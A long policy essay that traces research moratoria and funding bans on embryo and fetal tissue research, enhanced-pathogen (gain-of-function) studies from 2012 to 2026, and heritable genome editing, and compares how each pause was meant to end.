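NIH used its new freedom cautiously. In October 1993, news that researchers at George Washington University had "cloned" a human embryo caused a public stir. Early in 1994, NIH appointed a Human Embryo Research Panel to advise on what it should fund. The NIH director's advisory committee endorsed the panel's report that December. Within hours, Clinton rejected one of the panel's recommendations by directing NIH not to fund the creation of embryos for research. He did not address the others, so NIH might still fund research on embryos that fertility patients no longer needed.

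The Republicans had just won Congress, and they closed that opening the following year. Their provision, known as the Dickey-Wicker amendment, is a rider, meaning a condition attached to a spending bill. It bars the use of the bill's funds to create human embryos for research. It also bars research in which embryos are destroyed, discarded or knowingly exposed to greater risk than the regulations allow for fetuses. NBAC's *Legal and Policy Considerations*, a chapter of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's 1997 report on cloning, lists the provision in the funding laws for both fiscal 1996 and fiscal 1997. (A separate rider, on edited embryos, dates from 2015.)

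The rider expires with the fiscal year on 30 September, but its opponents still have to act to end the suspension. The drafters of each year's bill can start from the previous year's text, so opponents need a majority to remove the rider. They tried in July 1996 and failed. They could also vote against the whole bill, but holding up funding for the departments of health, labor and education would be out of proportion to the goal of getting money for embryo research.

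In the fierce early debates, supporters of the rider invoked Nazi atrocities, and opponents invoked the Flat Earth Society. Cook-Deegan considered the dispute a major reason Congress failed for two years to pass that spending bill as a separate law. Even so, Congress has renewed the rider for three decades.

The House and Senate bills for fiscal 2026 both kept the rider, according to *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025) from ERLC, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, which supports the rider. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026) reports that Congress then enacted that year's health, labor and education funding as part of a larger package. Because both bills kept the rider, the final law almost certainly did too. The rider's term ended on 30 September 2026, and it remains in force after that date only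 if the next funding law or a stopgap renews it.

The rider's wording allows federal funding for some research on embryonic stem cells, which can grow indefinitely in a laboratory and develop into any tissue of the body. Researchers cannot use federal money to create a new line of these cells, because doing so destroys an embryo. But under a 2009 policy, they can use it to study approved lines that somebody else has already produced. NIH (2026) counts 503 such lines, more than 200 of them with mutations linked to disease.

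### Human cells in animal embryos

NIH can also suspend funding without action by Congress. In September 2015 it announced that it would not fund research that put human pluripotent stem cells, which can form any tissue, into very early embryos of other vertebrates. Scientists hoped that such mixed animals, called chimeras, might one day grow human organs for transplant. The concern was that the human cells might also end up in the animals' brains, eggs or sperm.

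NIH said the pause would last while it considered revising its policy. It set no end date, but it had imposed the pause itself and could end it, and it got as far as drafting a replacement policy. In August 2016 it proposed lifting the general pause and having an internal steering committee review the most sensitive experiments before funding decisions. It also proposed some permanent limits, including wider restrictions on breeding the animals.

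The public had a month to comment on the 2016 proposal, which then stalled. The pause was still in place in 2021, when a team working without NIH money reported growing human cells inside monkey embryos. NIH is not known to have adopted the proposal or formally lifted the pause since. As with the Ethics Advisory Board's advice on IVF, though on a smaller scale, officials had a workable replacement but no obligation to finish it.

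### New restrictions in 2026

The fetal-tissue dispute had meanwhile reopened. In June 2019, the first Trump administration stopped NIH's own scientists from using tissue from abortions and required an extra review for outside researchers seeking grants to use it. The Biden administration reversed this in April 2021. On 22 January 2026, NIH went further than in 2019 and ended funding for all research using tissue from elective abortions, in its own laboratories and elsewhere. The next day, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was directing the rest of the department to align with the policy.

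UCSF's *NIH Fetal Tissue Change of Policy* states that the university's researchers may still use tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths. The policy also does not affect cell lines made from fetal cells years ago, according to The Independent's *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*. Neither the department nor NIH presented the new rule as provisional, so it is a ban on funding. It may still be temporary, since federal policy on fetal tissue has changed with the party in the White House in 1993, 2019, 2021 and 2026.

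The official reasons for the restrictions have changed more than the policy. Fierce Biotech's *NIH imposes full ban of aborted fetal tissue in research* (2026) contrasts the administration's 2019 justification, the dignity of human life, with the new emphasis on better research models. NIH argues that organoids (miniature tissues grown from cells), tissue chips and computer methods now offer robust alternatives. But the department's statement still cites human dignity alongside "gold-standard science".

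NIH also cites falling demand. It funded 77 projects that used fetal tissue in 2024 and says such work has declined sharply since 2019. The decline is weaker evidence of falling demand than it appears, because the first restrictions began that year and researchers may have avoided a field in which their funding depended on the next election. The government had also decided in September 2025 not to renew 17 projects, including some on cancer and HIV.

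On 23 January 2026, NIH then paused its approval of new embryonic stem cell lines while it assesses whether researchers still need them. It asked for comments by 24 April on where newer methods could and could not replace embryonic cells. Scientists can still use the approved lines, and NIH had not added one since December 2023, so the immediate effect is probably small. But NIH set no deadline for the assessment and did not say what finding would lead it to resume approvals. The notice of the pause was still on NIH's registry page after the comment period had closed.

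### What moved to private clinics

None of these funding limits outlawed the research. After 1980, IVF research continued at centres funded by patients' fees, donations and other non-federal money. Most of it took place outside the research mainstream.

The federal rules on human subjects applied to institutions that took federal money for research on people, so they largely did not cover clinics that took none. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the moratorium had removed "the most direct line of authority" by which the government could influence embryo research and infertility treatment. A funder can require consent forms, safety checks and published results only from people who seek its money. Cook-Deegan adds that the government lost the ability even to monitor the work.

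Most private biotechnology firms followed NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA even though the guidelines did not bind them. Private IVF clinics had no comparably detailed federal standards to copy, because the government had no research programme to write them for. By refusing to fund any of the research, the government also gave up a chance to show what acceptable research looked like.

Some influence remained, and Congress could have regulated the clinics directly. In 1992 it passed a law that required them to report their success rates and directed the health department to design a model program for inspecting embryo laboratories, which states could adopt. But patients can learn little from published pregnancy rates about what a laboratory does with the embryos it doesn't implant. NBAC also counted ten states whose research laws were worded broadly enough to include early embryos, and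 some of these laws arguably covered private work.

Federally funded scientists generally obeyed the restrictions, although many thought them unwise. By 1997 Cook-Deegan knew of only one possible breach, involving Mark Hughes, a researcher who lost his federal funding while the facts were still in dispute. The moratorium worked as a way of controlling federal spending, but it was a poor tool for stopping embryo research or making sure that it was done well.

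### The case against the research

Many opponents would say that no review process can make destroying embryos acceptable. In comments to NIH, the National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) and three Catholic medical and disability groups state that the dignity of every person begins at fertilisation. If that is right, a researcher who destroys an embryo to obtain stem cells kills one person for the possible benefit of others. The researcher's skill, the promise of the treatment and the approval of review boards do not change this. We do not allow lethal experiments on adults even when the results would be useful, and on this view an embryo has the same claim to protection.

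Supporters often reply that many of these embryos are left over from fertility treatment and would be discarded anyway. The national commission of the 1970s had rejected a similar argument about fetuses, saying that a planned abortion did not justify exposing a fetus to greater risk. Someone who thinks an embryo is a person can apply the same principle to embryos. Supporters can accept the principle for fetuses and reject it for embryos a few days old only by arguing that the two differ morally, which is the original disagreement.

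Fetal tissue research raises a different problem because the fetus is already dead when researchers receive the tissue. Opponents object that using it makes researchers, and the taxpayers who fund them, complicit in the abortion, and that the possible medical benefit could make abortion easier to choose. The 1988 panel's safeguards address the second objection. Donation is less likely to influence a woman's decision if doctors discuss it only after she has decided. Researchers could in principle study whether any influence remains, but finding none would not answer the objection about complicity.

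Separately, a citizen who believes that embryo research is killing can reasonably object to paying for it, even where it is legal. A funding ban fully meets that objection, even if the work continues elsewhere. By this standard, the move of research to private clinics is not a failure, and the Office of Technology Assessment's complaint matters little because it rests on the view that the government should guide the research. An opponent who mainly wants to protect embryos has more reason to worry about that complaint, because private laboratories can also destroy embryos and may do so under fewer rules.

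Opponents also had grounds to distrust an end condition that depended on expert advice. The Ethics Advisory Board, the tissue panel and the embryo panel each found some contested research acceptable. This suggests to supporters that careful people tend to reach a similar answer given time, but someone who thinks the research is wrong in principle may see it as a sign that a panel asked to set conditions for allowing research will usually find some. Both sides could read the same reports without changing their views, so the decision went back to a politician each time.

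The dispute fits what Herzog and Parson call a principled-conflict moratorium. Berg and his colleagues could end most of their pause once they had a credible plan for containing the bacteria. No safety finding could have ended this suspension, because safety was never the main objection. Cook-Deegan notes that this was awkward for biomedical researchers, who are used to settling arguments by experiment and were facing moral beliefs often grounded in theology.

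The dispute could still shrink if researchers no longer needed cells from embryos. Many already use induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming ordinary adult cells without destroying an embryo. NIH reports that its support for these cells is rising steadily, while its support for embryonic stem cells has roughly levelled off since 2019. In response to NIH's request for comments, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) called continued investment in embryonic cells essential, and it still regards them as the "gold standard" for the ability to form any tissue. If induced cells do eventually replace them, Congress could keep renewing the rider every year even though it would block very little research.

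## Pathogen-enhancement research since 2012: three pauses

Virologists or the US government have paused research on enhanced viruses three times since 2012 without settling the dispute over it. Unlike the embryo dispute, this one is mostly about safety, so it should suit a moratorium better. The first pause was supposed to last 60 days but lasted a year. The second had no end date and lasted more than three years. The third began in May 2025 and was still in force in mid-November 2026.

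### What the research is and why it divides experts

Gain-of-function research alters a microbe or toxin in a way that could make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. Its aims are to predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare other countermeasures for an outbreak, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Much of this work is uncontroversial. The dispute is about a small part of it that could produce a virus able to cause a pandemic.

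H5N1 bird flu became the test case for pathogen-enhancement research. By 2012, about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died, although doctors had probably missed many mild cases. But the virus rarely spread between people. Supporters of the research wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so, and which mutations to look for in wild birds and poultry. They argued that the virus mutates in nature anyway, so it was better to find out first in a secure laboratory.

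Opponents replied that laboratories have accidents and that the people who would die in a pandemic had never agreed to the risk. They also doubted that the findings would much improve surveillance or vaccines, and worried that published results would help someone build a weapon.

Both camps accept that the expected harm is the chance of a pandemic multiplied by the number of deaths. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people comes to 2,000 expected deaths. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one high-containment laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, and an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million lives.

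Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who does this research, answered in 2015 that his own laboratory's precautions made a pandemic far less likely than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier's figure is very hard to believe. No accident record could support it, and multiplying the effects of several safeguards assumes that they fail independently, whereas a tired worker may neglect more than one. But Lipsitch and Inglesby had to rely on accident data from other kinds of laboratories, and their own range of expected deaths spans a factor of 700. In this field, a moratorium that lasts "until the risks are understood" could last a long time.

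### January 2012: sixty days that became a year

In late 2011, Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin were preparing to publish studies in which they had made H5N1 transmissible between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone repeat the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals.

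The researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of their work and the precautions they took, and they called for an international forum to discuss it. But they did not say what the forum had to decide or who would judge whether the discussion had been good enough.

The 60-day pause was due to end on 20 March. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva recommended a longer pause without setting a new end date. The NSABB then changed its mind and supported publishing both studies in full, as did the US health department. That settled the argument over publication, but the pause continued. Luiggi reported in *Extended H5N1 Moratorium?* that Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, had urged researchers to respect an extension. "The question is for how long," he told a Senate committee.

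In October, CIDRAP wrote that the pause had lasted eight months "without a clear end in sight". The journal *mBio* published commentaries that month in which the participants disagreed about what they were waiting for. Fauci wanted the pause to continue until people outside the field, including the public, had discussed why anyone should do these experiments and how to report them. Fouchier, Kawaoka and their colleague Adolfo García-Sastre wanted it to end because, in their view, its purpose was to give them time to explain their work, and they had done so.

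The researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013 with another letter to *Science* and *Nature*, signed by 40 people. They wrote that the pause's aims had been met in some countries and were close to being met in others. Scientists could resume if their governments and institutions had approved the work. Those in countries that had not yet decided on conditions, including the United States, should wait, as should US-funded researchers elsewhere. The US health department published its criteria for funding such work the following month.

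Ending the pause country by country was sensible, because if every government had needed to agree first, the slowest could have held up all the others. The pause's weakness was that its aims could be met without an independent assessment finding that the benefits justified the risk. The researchers could explain the benefits and describe their precautions themselves, and governments had only to review their policies.

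### October 2014: a funding pause until a new policy

Within two years the US government stopped the work again. In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories did not make serious mistakes. In July a group of scientists including Lipsitch called for a halt to experiments that could create new pandemic pathogens until there had been an objective and credible assessment of their risks and benefits.

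On 17 October the White House announced that the government would not release new money for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Scientists could still study and test natural strains unless they expected the tests to make the strains more dangerous. The government asked researchers who already had public or private funding for the restricted work to stop it voluntarily.

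The funding pause would last until the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research after a broad deliberation. The announcement named the NSABB and the National Academies to carry out the deliberation but set no date for the policy. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

*The New York Times* reported when the pause ended that NIH had used the exemption for ten of the 21 projects originally stopped, five on influenza and five on MERS. These projects were able to continue before there was a new policy, which suggests that the pause's original scope was too broad. It included efforts to develop mice that fall ill with MERS, which researchers needed to test drugs and vaccines against a disease that was killing people at the time.

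The pause produced a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, for which NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific about $1.1 million. The firm compared the risks of altered viruses with those of natural strains, but it could not estimate how often accidents would cause an outbreak, because the data on human error in biological laboratories were too poor. Fouchier and his critics had given very different estimates of that frequency.

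In May 2016 the NSABB concluded from this and other evidence that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies was risky enough to need extra oversight. The White House issued guidance for reviewing that subset in January 2017. On 19 December 2017 the health department turned the guidance into a working procedure, and NIH lifted the pause.

The pause lasted 38 months. The NSABB's advice arrived almost exactly halfway through, so the government took about as long to turn the advice into a policy as its advisers had spent on the assessment. A change of administration explains part of the time the government took. But the design of the pause put no pressure on officials to finish, and the delay had few consequences for them.

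### May 2025: a suspension with a deadline for its replacement

The 2017 procedure also proved temporary. The Biden administration issued a broader oversight policy in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 and that institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the policy.

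The White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight and claimed that COVID-19 had "revealed the risk". Whether the pandemic was connected to a laboratory is still disputed. The order called for guidance on suspending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required agency heads to send any exceptions to the science office for review. The suspension would last "at least until the completion of the policy" that would replace the 2024 one. The science office had 120 days to write the new policy.

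The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and NIH announced it on 28 July.

Researchers had to work out whether the suspension applied to them. NIH issued a notice two days after the order and another on 18 June 2025. According to the training company CITI Program, awardees had to review their research by 30 June, 12 days after the second notice.

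The suspension also continued after the policy was completed. The words "at least" had set only a minimum length, and the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) extends the suspension until agencies have issued guidance on applying the policy and the new review system is running. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that flagged projects "remain paused" until NIH has its own requirements in place.

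For some of the suspended research there is now no end to wait for. The policy sorts the work into two classes:

- Dangerous gain-of-function research may not receive federal money at all. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition.
- Potential gain-of-function research may receive federal money if a new independent board reviews it and recommends it, having made sure that it does not fall into the prohibited class.

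A scientist whose project was suspended in 2025 could find that the pause had become a ban. The science office must review the policy at least every four years, but no finding would automatically lift the ban.

Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review board. The policy's opening section gives them 180 days for the guidance, but a later section gives them 120. NIH is working to the shorter deadline, which fell on 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, with entries up to 16 November, still described the flagged research as paused and told institutions to keep watching for guidance. NIH had issued guidance three days earlier on screening orders of synthetic DNA, which falls under a different part of the same executive order.

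Even prompt guidance would not restart all the research at once. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review panels, which they need before they can submit a proposal for potential gain-of-function work. The federal board then aims to finish each review within 90 days. If an institution and the board both took the full time, the board's recommendation would arrive in mid-April 2027, almost two years after the order, and the agency would still have to decide whether to fund the project.

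### Three designs compared

| Pause | Stated end | Who could end it | If nobody acted | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary H5N1 pause, January 2012 | After 60 days | The researchers | It would lapse | One year |
| US funding pause, October 2014 | When the government adopts a new policy | The US government | It would continue | 38 months |
| US funding suspension, May 2025 | Not before completion of a policy due in 120 days | The US government | It would continue | Over 18 months by mid-November 2026 |

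The 2012 pause was due to lapse automatically after 60 days, but there was no process for using that time. When the 60 days ran out, the researchers could either restart during a public controversy or keep waiting for an outcome they had not defined. They waited, partly because the agencies that funded many of them wanted them to, and in practice someone then had to decide to end the pause.

Each step of the process set for the 2014 pause took place, but the pause also needed a deadline for officials to publish either a policy or an explanation for the delay. The 2025 order came closer because it had both a process and a deadline, but the deadline applied only to the people writing the policy. When they missed it, they faced no consequences, and laboratories still could not resume the suspended work.

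If the science office missed its deadline, projects could have gone through review under the 2024 policy until the new rules were ready. Institutions had been prepared to start applying that policy the day after the order. This fallback would have limited the harm from delay without leaving the research unsupervised, but the administration would probably have refused it because it thought existing oversight was too weak. Letting the suspension lapse on 2 September 2025 unless the President renewed it would have been a worse remedy. Someone who fears a pandemic would reasonably object that dangerous work should not restart because an office missed a deadline.

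### What an uncertain end costs a laboratory

Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses must pay for trained staff and special facilities even when no experiments are under way. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers have only a few years to produce results. When their project stops, they have to decide whether to wait or start something else, and the right choice depends on how long the pause will last.

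Suppose a hypothetical laboratory spends $50,000 a month to keep an idle team together, or $600,000 to disband the team and later train a new one. Keeping the team is cheaper only if the pause lasts less than 12 months. A laboratory that had known in October 2014 that the pause would last 38 months would have disbanded its team at once and spent $600,000. One that kept its team throughout, hoping each month for a decision the next, would have spent $1.9 million. A cautious laboratory might have waited 12 months and then disbanded its team, spending $1.2 million, twice what it would have spent if it had known the end date.

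If officials miss the end date they set for a pause, a laboratory can lose as much money as if they had set none. In this example, a laboratory that expected the 2025 suspension to end after 120 days would have kept its team, expecting to spend about $200,000. After 18 months it would have spent $900,000. The example leaves out other work the team could do in the meantime, which would reduce the loss, and young scientists' careers that end because they have nothing to publish, which would increase it.

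A vague scope adds to the problem because researchers may not know whether they have to stop. When the 2014 pause began, Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, found that it affected several of his projects, including work on a mouse model of MERS. NIH later exempted the MERS projects.

The 2026 policy does not clearly separate research it prohibits from research that may go to a review board. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the government has replaced a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the consequences of the research. The policy prohibits federal funding for work with a "substantial risk" of producing one of seven outcomes, such as a microbe that spreads more easily, if serious harm to society could follow. Work with only the "potential" to produce such an outcome, meaning that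 experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", may go to the review board. A 10% chance is certainly not trivial, but the policy sets no number at which a risk becomes substantial. A law-firm summary published on Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, calls the distinction "critical" and advises institutions to adopt procedures that they can defend.

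The scope has also grown since the suspension began. The 2025 order covered work that "seeks or achieves" a dangerous outcome, and the policy adds work with a substantial risk of one. The policy also adds animals and plants to the order's mention of human populations that might become more susceptible to disease. A researcher who correctly decided in June 2025 that the suspension did not apply to their work may have to reassess it.

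Researchers must confirm in writing how they have classified their work. If work that began outside the prohibited definition might now meet it, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their current grants and be barred from new federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Many scientists will probably avoid research that comes close to the definition, and some harmless or useful research will stop even though the policy allows it.

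The ASM, a professional society of microbiologists, complained that the policy defines several categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would impede the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the United States should instead invest in facilities and training to make the work safe. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar concerns among specialists in infectious disease and biosafety. The government has partly addressed these concerns by exempting the development of essential medical products and countermeasures from the prohibition and by letting agencies request a 30-day review in an emergency or for national security. But researchers often cannot tell in advance whether a basic experiment will lead to a vaccine, so these provisions help most with work already close to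 a product.

### Did the work resume too soon?

Critics of the research complain that the first two pauses ended before anyone had dealt with the danger. In March 2013, two months after the flu researchers ended their own pause, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, wrote in *Nature* that governments and funders still urgently needed to address the risks.

In 2017 Lipsitch called the new review procedure a small step forward, but said that the experiments had produced only modest knowledge and had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. In February 2019 *Science* reported that the health department had approved H5N1 projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier without announcing it. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the public could not see how the reviewers had weighed the risks. The review system had grown out of a public risk assessment, but it made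 its decisions in private, which was a poor way to persuade people who already distrusted it.

The complaint is strongest for 2013. Like the organisers of Asilomar, the researchers who ended the pause wanted to resume work, but they had no equivalent of Asilomar's graded containment to offer. The government stopped much the same work again 21 months later. By 2017 the critics had at least received the assessment they had asked for. The assessment could not supply the accident rates they most wanted, and waiting another year would not have helped, because nobody was collecting the data.

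No known outbreak has come from the H5N1 transmission studies, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. If Lipsitch and Inglesby were right that each laboratory's yearly risk of causing a disaster was between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, a handful of laboratories would most likely work for decades without one.

Wain-Hobson thinks the third pause has ended well, at least on paper. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he calls the 2026 policy "long-awaited", interprets it as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and welcomes its inclusion of mirror organisms. The prohibition he describes applies only to federally funded work. The President's order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research funded in other ways, but in July 2026 the US government was still promising that a working group would explore the options. In the meantime, institutions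 that take federal money for life-science research must report such work every year, even when someone else funds it. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight.

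## Heritable genome editing: the dispute over whether to name an end

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of a sperm, an egg or an early embryo and then using it to start a pregnancy. The child carries the change and can pass it on. In somatic editing, doctors use the same tools to change cells in a patient's body, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. Researchers can also edit embryos in a laboratory without implanting them, usually growing them for no more than 14 days after they are created.

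Most proposed moratoria on heritable editing would still allow laboratory research, so scientists could keep collecting safety evidence during the suspension. Almost nobody in the debate thinks doctors should try to make edited babies now. People disagree about whether to call this restraint a moratorium and whether anyone can say what would end it.

### American discretion and German criminal law

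In the 1980s, NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee began reviewing gene therapy. The Council for Responsible Genetics, an advocacy group, urged it in 1985 to ban heritable genetic changes outright, but a subcommittee deliberately kept the softer wording, which said the committee would not consider such changes "at present". Germany made them a crime. Cook-Deegan recalls that nobody then knew how to make these changes safely, so a ban seemed to give up little.

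Mitochondria, small structures inside most of our cells, carry a few dozen genes of their own, which a child inherits only from the mother. Some women carry faulty versions that cause serious disease. In 1995, Donald Rubinstein and colleagues proposed moving the nucleus from such a woman's egg into a donor's egg whose own nucleus had been removed, then fertilising it with her husband's sperm. The child would get nearly all its genes from the couple and healthy mitochondria from the donor. A daughter would pass those mitochondria on to her own children, so a moratorium on inherited genetic changes could block the treatment even though it involved no gene splicing.

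The American committee could have agreed to review the proposal, though it might not have needed to, because its remit was recombinant DNA and the technique used none. In Germany, a doctor who did what the couple asked would very likely have committed a crime. Amending the law would have meant a long delay and a public argument about what Cook-Deegan considered a private family decision. He could not identify anyone whom the German law would protect from a particular harm.

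The example is a good argument against writing a ban before anyone knows what the technique will involve. But Cook-Deegan chose an unusually mild technique, and a committee that can easily reconsider mild proposals can do the same for worrying ones. Someone who opposes all inherited changes would see Germany's delay as a benefit. The American wording also did little to restrain private clinics. Cook-Deegan had heard that a pregnancy using this technique or a similar one was already under way without federal research money.

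### The 2015 conditions and the 2018 births

CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made editing far easier in the 2010s. In 2015 Chinese scientists announced that they had used it on a human embryo that could not have developed into a baby. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on editing the human germline (the sperm, eggs and embryos through which DNA passes to the next generation). That December, the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, chaired the summit.

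In their conclusions, published in Issues in Science and Technology as *On Human Gene Editing*, the organisers endorsed laboratory research. They said any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until scientists had dealt with the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application" (quoted by the Innovative Genomics Institute). They also called for regular review as knowledge and opinion changed, but they set no date and gave nobody the job of declaring either condition met.

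Over the next three years, expert bodies became more open to heritable editing. In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies recommended that regulators permit trials to prevent severe single-gene disorders under strict oversight, and called for neither a moratorium nor a ban. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded in July 2018 that heritable editing could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* cites the German Ethics Council's observation that opinion had moved from "impermissible as long as" the risks had not been determined to "permissible if" they were. The two rules are logically almost the same, but they differ a good deal politically because the second treats eventual approval as the expected outcome.

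In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Cohen (2019) reports in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* that at least half a dozen other scientists had known what he was planning or had done, and kept it confidential at his request. A Chinese court later sent He to prison for three years.

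He Jiankui made his claims at a second international summit, in Hong Kong. Its organisers condemned the experiment but rejected calls for a moratorium (Michigan Public, 2018). Soon afterwards, leaders of American and Chinese academies called for "broad scientific consensus" on standards for editing embryos. Critics writing for The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, noted that the first summit, in 2015, had called for "broad societal consensus". They accused the leaders of reserving for like-minded scientists a decision that the first summit had left to society.

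### What the 2019 signatories proposed

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on making genetically modified children. The lead author was Eric Lander, head of the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre in Massachusetts. The other signatories included Paul Berg and two of the main developers of CRISPR, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier. The group proposed two stages.

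1. For a fixed period, governments would pledge not to allow any clinical use. The signatories suggested that five years might be appropriate, and each country would decide its own length.
2. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it first did three things. It would give public notice and discuss the plan internationally, for perhaps two years. It would assess openly whether the use was justified. And it would make sure that the use had broad support among its own people.

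A coordinating body, possibly under the World Health Organization, would host the international discussion but could not overrule a country. Lander and his co-signatories denied that their proposed moratorium was a permanent ban. Countries would join voluntarily and could adopt different policies, and laboratory research and somatic editing would continue. The signatories had also not decided that heritable editing was wrong. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* quotes them as writing, "At this stage, no outcomes should be foreclosed."

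Journalists gave conflicting accounts of the same proposal. Reints (2019), in *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*, reported a period of around five years, while the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported a temporary stop "with no firm expiration". Both are partly right. The absolute halt has a fixed term, but no use becomes permitted automatically when it expires. A government that did nothing in the sixth year would still be bound by its promise not to approve any use until it had met the conditions.

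A country that pledged a moratorium in March 2019, set its length at five years and then gave two years' notice could have approved its first case in March 2026 at the earliest. Any further delay would have depended on how long its people took to agree.

### Length, pathway and the word itself

Jennifer Doudna, another inventor of CRISPR, declined Zhang's request to sign. She wanted strict regulation that would prevent any use until the scientific, ethical and societal issues were resolved. She told the news site STAT, in remarks quoted by BioEdge, that a moratorium would be "of indefinite length" and offer no route to responsible use.

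Landon Getz and Graham Dellaire, in The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, called the complaint about length "somewhat of a straw man", since the proposal was explicitly temporary. They are right about the first stage, but Doudna has a better case about the second, which could last forever if agreement never came. Her own alternative could also last forever. It sets no date, and someone would have to decide when the ethical and societal issues were resolved. Her complaint about the pathway is only partly fair. The signatories did list steps that a country would have to take before allowing a use, but they left open whether any country should take them. Getz noted in reply to a reader that the 2018 summit had called for a "translational pathway", a route from the laboratory to patients.

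Doudna had called for a moratorium in 2015, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes*, but by 2019 she thought the time for one had passed. She instead wanted penalties that scientists would know about in advance, such as losing their funding, laboratories and the chance to publish. She also feared that a moratorium would drive people into hiding.

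Baltimore agreed that germline editing was not yet safe or medically justified, but he saw no need for a moratorium and told Cohen that the signatories were "forcing the issue to become one of semantics". According to Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies*, the bioethicist Alta Charo similarly saw "only a dictionary" between the new call and earlier statements. Berg admitted that the change was mostly semantic, but he thought it mattered. Two conferences had called such experiments irresponsible and He Jiankui had still gone ahead, so in Berg's view scientists needed to say plainly that nobody should do this.

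The word "moratorium" probably would not have stopped He Jiankui, who was already determined to be first. It might have affected the people he confided in, who could have found it easier to report a breach of an explicit rule than conduct a committee had called irresponsible, though nobody can test this now.

### Enforcement and the choice of five years

BioEdge attributes three further objections jointly to Baltimore, Harvard Medical School dean George Daley, and Harvard geneticist George Church: nobody could enforce a moratorium, and it was unclear how long it would last or who had the authority to end it.

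Lander conceded much of the first point. "There's no way we can legally drag a country to jail," he said, and he relied on international disapproval instead. Church answered that laws in the United States, China and elsewhere were already stricter than a voluntary pledge, and that scientists needed better "carrots and sticks". The signatories counted about 30 countries whose laws directly or indirectly prevented heritable editing. The CNN journalist Hunt (2026) reported in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that the count was 70 by July 2026, though the two totals may use different definitions.

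A pledge adds most in countries without such laws. Schaefer (2019), in *A case against a moratorium on germline gene editing*, accepts that it could discourage scientists from looking for a country with weak rules. An American fertility doctor had earlier carried out part of a mitochondrial replacement in Mexico because he thought the rules there were laxer.

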